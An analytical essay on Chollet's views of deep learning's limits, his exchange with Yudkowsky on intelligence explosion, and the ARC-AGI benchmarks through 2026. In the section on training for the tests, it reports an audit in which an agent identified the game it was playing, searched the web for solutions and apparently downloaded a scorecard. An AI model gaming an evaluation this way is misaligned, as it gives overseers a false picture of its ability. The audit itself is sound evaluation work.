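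But this example can also be read as a success for deep learning, because the model developed the shorthand itself. A reasoning model is usually a Transformer, and gradient descent sets its weights. The loop that feeds each token back in is fixed and hand-written, like the loop in a recurrent network, and Chollet still classed recurrent networks as deep learning despite that loop. He expected a discrete search to assemble a new model for each task, whereas a reasoning model uses the same network across tasks and only the text changes.

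Chollet gave two main reasons why recurrent networks were so limited: each step is a smooth transformation, and information passes between steps as a point in a continuous space. The second reason doesn't apply to reasoning models, because they keep a growing record in discrete tokens. This is a real departure from the networks he criticized, although a smaller one than he forecast.

The software around a model, or harness, also affects how well it does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness that carried its reasoning forward and 70.3% with the standard one. Memory matters, as Chollet said it would. But these settings contain no strategy for the games and only preserve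 what the network has already worked out, whereas AlphaGo's hand-written search decided which lines of play to examine.

The verdict on both posts depends on whether a reasoning model that runs code counts as a hybrid or as deep learning. If it is a hybrid, the forecast largely came true within about seven years, and the limits in the first post apply only to networks that answer directly. If it is deep learning, Chollet was wrong about reasoning, and the system he forecast has yet to arrive. He can't consistently count these models as hybrids when they succeed and as deep learning when they fail. Under either definition, reasoning models come much closer than AlphaGo did to what Chollet wanted, which was for the whole system to be learned "with little or no human involvement".

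### AGI and the "robot apocalypse"

At the end of the second post, Chollet writes that the system he has described could be interpreted as an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He then tells readers not to expect a "singularitarian robot apocalypse", which he calls "a pure fantasy", and says the post is not the place to critique it. The 2025 edition repeats the passage almost word for word.

Neither post gives an argument for this. The first explains why the networks of 2017 were far from human-level intelligence, which is a reason not to fear those networks. The second describes a system designed to overcome their limits. In the 2025 edition Chollet adds that each problem would need to be solved only once, because every AI would share the library, "making them constantly self-improving". Self-improvement with little human involvement is close to what worries people about AGI. Chollet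 doesn't discuss what goals such a system would pursue or whether anyone could stop it.

Chollet supplied the missing critique four months later in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which his website dates to 27 November 2017. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until the machines had left humans far behind. Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialized for some environment and problems. He wrote that people with exceptional minds do not gain exceptional power, and that most human ability lies in civilization's books, tools and institutions, so no single AI could outdo civilization. He also expected bottlenecks to slow any self-improving system. He had argued since 2012 that science advances at a steady pace even though the resources put into it grow exponentially.

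Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered on 6 December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that this average is dominated by worlds with no pattern to learn. He gave the example of Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

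(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

so 150 heads and 75 tails give 151/227, or about 67%. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, which makes it more general than a rule that always answers 73%. In a world with patterns, one learner can be far more general than another, whatever the theorem implies about worlds without them.

Yudkowsky also thought that human geniuses reveal little about the upper limit of intelligence, because human brains are all so alike. For example, the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would not have shown that people couldn't reach the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human, without studying human games.

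These replies refute the theorem and the argument from human geniuses. Go is a weaker comparison, since a computer can play millions of games quickly and always determine who won, while most research depends on slow experiments. Chollet's point about bottlenecks therefore holds up better. Yudkowsky agreed that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear, though he blamed human bureaucracy. He guessed that processors a thousand times faster would speed up AI research by a factor of five at most, and thought that researchers who could think a thousand times faster might speed it up by a factor of 50. That would still be a drastic change, but it is a guess, and he said he was not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

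Even if Chollet is right about bottlenecks, he has shown only that AI would improve gradually. An AGI that arrived gradually could still do enormous harm if someone misused it or if it pursued goals its makers had not intended. Chollet did warn against using AI to manipulate people, in *What Worries Me About AI* (March 2018), but that warning concerns what companies do with AI and leaves open whether people could control an AGI.

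Chollet's own timetable has made the question more pressing. In March 2026 he discussed his plans on *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, an episode of the Lightcone podcast from around the launch of ARC-AGI-3. According to Summify, he predicted AGI by 2030, at about the time of the sixth or seventh version of ARC-AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the book published a year earlier, in which he expected research on guiding program search with networks to keep growing for 10 to 20 years. He also thinks the code for an AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines long. Anyone who obtained a program that short could copy it in seconds, though they might still need its library and enough computing power to run it.

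## ARC-AGI as a test of the argument, 2019 to 2026

Chollet's 2017 posts gave no way to measure how far a system can generalize beyond its experience. He proposed one in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and published a set of puzzles that applied it. The puzzles grew into the ARC-AGI series, which had three versions by 2026. AI systems now score above 90% on all three, but it is less clear what the scores prove.

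### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. A program that beats everyone at chess may be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start (its priors) and what it has seen since (its experience). Leaving out some weights, his formula is

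intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that is missing from the simplest solution to the training examples. It is therefore low for tasks that require only local generalization and high for tasks that require extreme generalization.

Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because Chollet defined its terms by the length of the shortest program that does a job, and no algorithm can find that length in general. His puzzles are a practical substitute. They limit priors and experience and test whether the system can still find the rule.

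### A test made of coloured grids

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of ARC-AGI-1. A task has at least two example pairs, usually about three, each made up of an input grid and an output grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker has two attempts to produce the output for a new input. Each task follows a different rule, and the rules assume only what young children know about objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

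Here is a small invented task, in which 0 stands for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
1000 → 1002      0100 → 0120      1100 → ?
1100 → 1122      0000 → 0000      0100 → ?
0000 → 0000      1000 → 1002      1100 → ?
```

The rule is to reflect the blue shape across the middle of the grid and colour the reflection red, so the answer is 1122, 0120, 1122. Sliding the shape across without reflecting it would also explain the second row of example 1, but it would wrongly turn the first row into 1020. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. People find this easy, but a network has only two examples to learn from, compared with 60,000 for the digit network in Chollet's textbook.

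The rule is also a two-step program, "reflect, then recolour". The winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations like these. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that such searches remained the dominant approach for the next three years. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop co-founded the foundation, which has run the competition since 2024.

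### From 10% to 88%

Chollet writes in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* that base models improved from 0% to only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 while growing 50,000-fold. This is his best evidence against the scaling view, because larger models became much better at almost everything else over the same period.

Scores began to rise quickly in 2024, when systems started adapting to each task during the test. The competition record rose from 33% to 55.5% that year (ARC Prize, 2024), and the main new technique was test-time training. In a typical version, the solver hides the output of one example and trains a copy of the network to predict it from the others. It creates more training data by rotating, flipping and recolouring all of the task's grids together. There are 8 orientations and 362,880 ways to swap the nine colours other than black, so one task has up to 2.9 million variants.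 The network then answers the test question. Chollet had said in 2017 that networks need a dense sampling of examples, and this method produces one from a single task.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI at about $20 a task, by ARC Prize's estimate, and 88% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. Those tasks are meant to teach the format, but training on them makes the comparison with base models somewhat uneven.

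ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its rules have more steps, and people need about 300 seconds for an average task, up from 30. The best competition entry of 2025, from an NVIDIA team called NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 a task. It used test-time training on a network already trained on artificial puzzles.

Commercial models did better at a higher price. Chollet and colleagues verified that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task, and 54% at $31 a task with a harness from the company Poetiq. The harness uses the model for program synthesis. It has the model write a program for each task, runs and checks the program, repairs any errors, and combines several runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

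By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's results table. In December Faisal reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the year's competition with 91.25% on the private tasks, using an open-source system that runs offline. Competition entries have a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. In January, Chollet and colleagues had written that high accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem but that efficiency still needed "fundamental science and new ideas", and Chen closed most of the efficiency gap within the year.

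Purely symbolic methods have contributed less. AlexNot, by Case and Danger, evolves programs and keeps those that describe a task's examples most compactly, using hand-written pattern-matchers to guide the search. It needs only 30 seconds of processor time per task, which left time in the competition to run NVARC's network as well. But a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, later scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, beating the two systems' joint result.

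### Games without instructions

In the second Keras post, Chollet gave learning a new video game as an example of extreme generalization. He wrote that people need little play time because they have already formed abstract, program-like models from earlier games. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests this ability directly.

Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and has at least six levels. The player has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first. They also tested each game for novelty. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

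The score for a level depends on how many actions people needed when they first played it:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. An agent that matches the baseline on the first five levels of an eight-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/36, or about 42%. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for hours or run thousands of simulations between moves without lowering its score, so the test measures how efficiently the model uses experience, not computation.

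Frontier models scored below 1% when the test came out, and GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, for $26,000, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", for $19,000. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning. Standard runs with more reasoning usually cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

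| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's own runs, fixing both problems raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model produced to a sixth of what it had been.

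The adapter score is the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. Memory explains only part of the progress, since OpenAI's models rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in two months without the adapter.

### Writing the rules down as code

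Some agents learn these games by building the kind of program-like model Chollet described. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a harness in which the agent works in a loop and a language model writes its current theory of a game as a program. The program takes the present state and an action, and predicts the next screen.

1. It replays every move made so far through the program and lists any wrong predictions.
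2. It revises the program until the predictions match the history.
3. It searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal or tests an uncertain rule.
4. It plays those moves one at a time, and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue when it touched a certain object. The harness cancelled the rest of the plan, and the model could then add the missing rule. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software, where it could also run code and keep notes.

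Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Without the last safeguard, the agent kept following plans that had already gone wrong, and these moves made up 58% of its actions.

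Simpler systems can also do well. Tufa Labs won the competition's mid-year ARC-AGI-3 prize with The Duck, which uses an open model with 27 billion parameters to play by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools worsened its performance, and that the team credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model an image of the board. Astra went further, inventing its symbolic shorthand without instructions from a harness.

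### Whether the systems need symbols

These results could mean that networks can now handle novelty, or that they can do so only with the search and symbolic methods Chollet asked for. The results particularly support his view that a network has to adapt during the test. Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, seven years after its release, and nearly all the progress came from systems that train, search or reason on each task as they attempt it.

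But the adaptation need not involve symbols, since test-time training is ordinary gradient descent. CompressARC, an extreme example that Chollet and colleagues describe, trains a randomly initialized network of only 76,000 weights on one puzzle at a time, with no other data and no branching search. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small Transformer from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half. These scores are far from perfect, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that networks need densely packed examples. CompressARC does not learn from the examples alone, however, because its architecture includes some helpful built-in assumptions.

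In the games, code seems to help weaker models most. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when it had to describe its theory in prose instead of code. Yet an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort also kept its theory in prose, and it finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This suggests that explicit programs aren't essential. But the agent still reasoned in written steps, so the result doesn't support the view that a network can learn a new game in a single pass.

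### Whether the tests became a training target

A third explanation is that companies, deliberately or not, trained their models for the tests. Chollet and colleagues found a clue in Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits. The model had evidently learned from ARC-AGI data. This evidence is limited because the public tasks and their colours are widely available online. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell how much the data helped the model or whether its use in training was intentional.

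The ARC Prize Foundation describes how such training could work. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, it would have a "dense sampling of the task space" and would hardly need to adapt during the test. This applies Chollet's 2017 argument to reasoning steps instead of labelled pictures. If the argument is right, a model could score highly on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with only local generalization.

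Some of the scores fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. But the ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and a long memory, which the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not, so a large drop does not prove overfitting. Zeng and colleagues note that no model whose training data predate ARC-AGI-3 has scored above 30% with the basic harness. Later models may have learned from the public games, but they are also more capable generally.

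Results on the public games deserve the most caution. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, audited earlier versions of an agent and found that it sometimes identified the game it was playing and searched the web for solutions. One run apparently downloaded a scorecard. Rodionov then removed the game's name and blocked the internet, and the agent scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5. Harnesses can also be tuned too closely to particular games. According to Noqta, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with the same harness.

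Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, although OpenAI's servers necessarily handle them during testing. Tufa Labs' winning entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% and avoided even this risk by running offline. DiG-bench, which another group released in August 2026, provides evidence from outside the series. It consists of text games with hidden rules and hidden ways to win. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra, which came out on 2 September, won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. OpenAI had little time to train on these particular games, so Astra probably had not simply learned them. It may well have practised on similar ones, but Chollet had said that people also learn from earlier games to master a new one quickly.

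The strongest evidence for real generalization therefore comes from ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench. Training for the test probably inflated scores on the older puzzles by an unknown amount. All these tests use small worlds with exact rules. Rodionov points out that ARC-AGI-3 is far simpler than the real world, where an agent could seldom write a complete program describing its surroundings and check it against every observation.

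### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will address the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. By December, the ARC Prize team was citing an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a product of the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning, memory and exploration. The team interprets this to mean that AI can now work exhaustively through an open problem once people have formalized it, which would still leave people to invent the problem or the concepts.

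A low score on ARC-AGI-4 may also mean something different from a low score on earlier versions. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. The first three versions used such tasks. Most people rarely invent a new concept, so if untrained people cannot pass ARC-AGI-4, a model could fail it and still match regular people.
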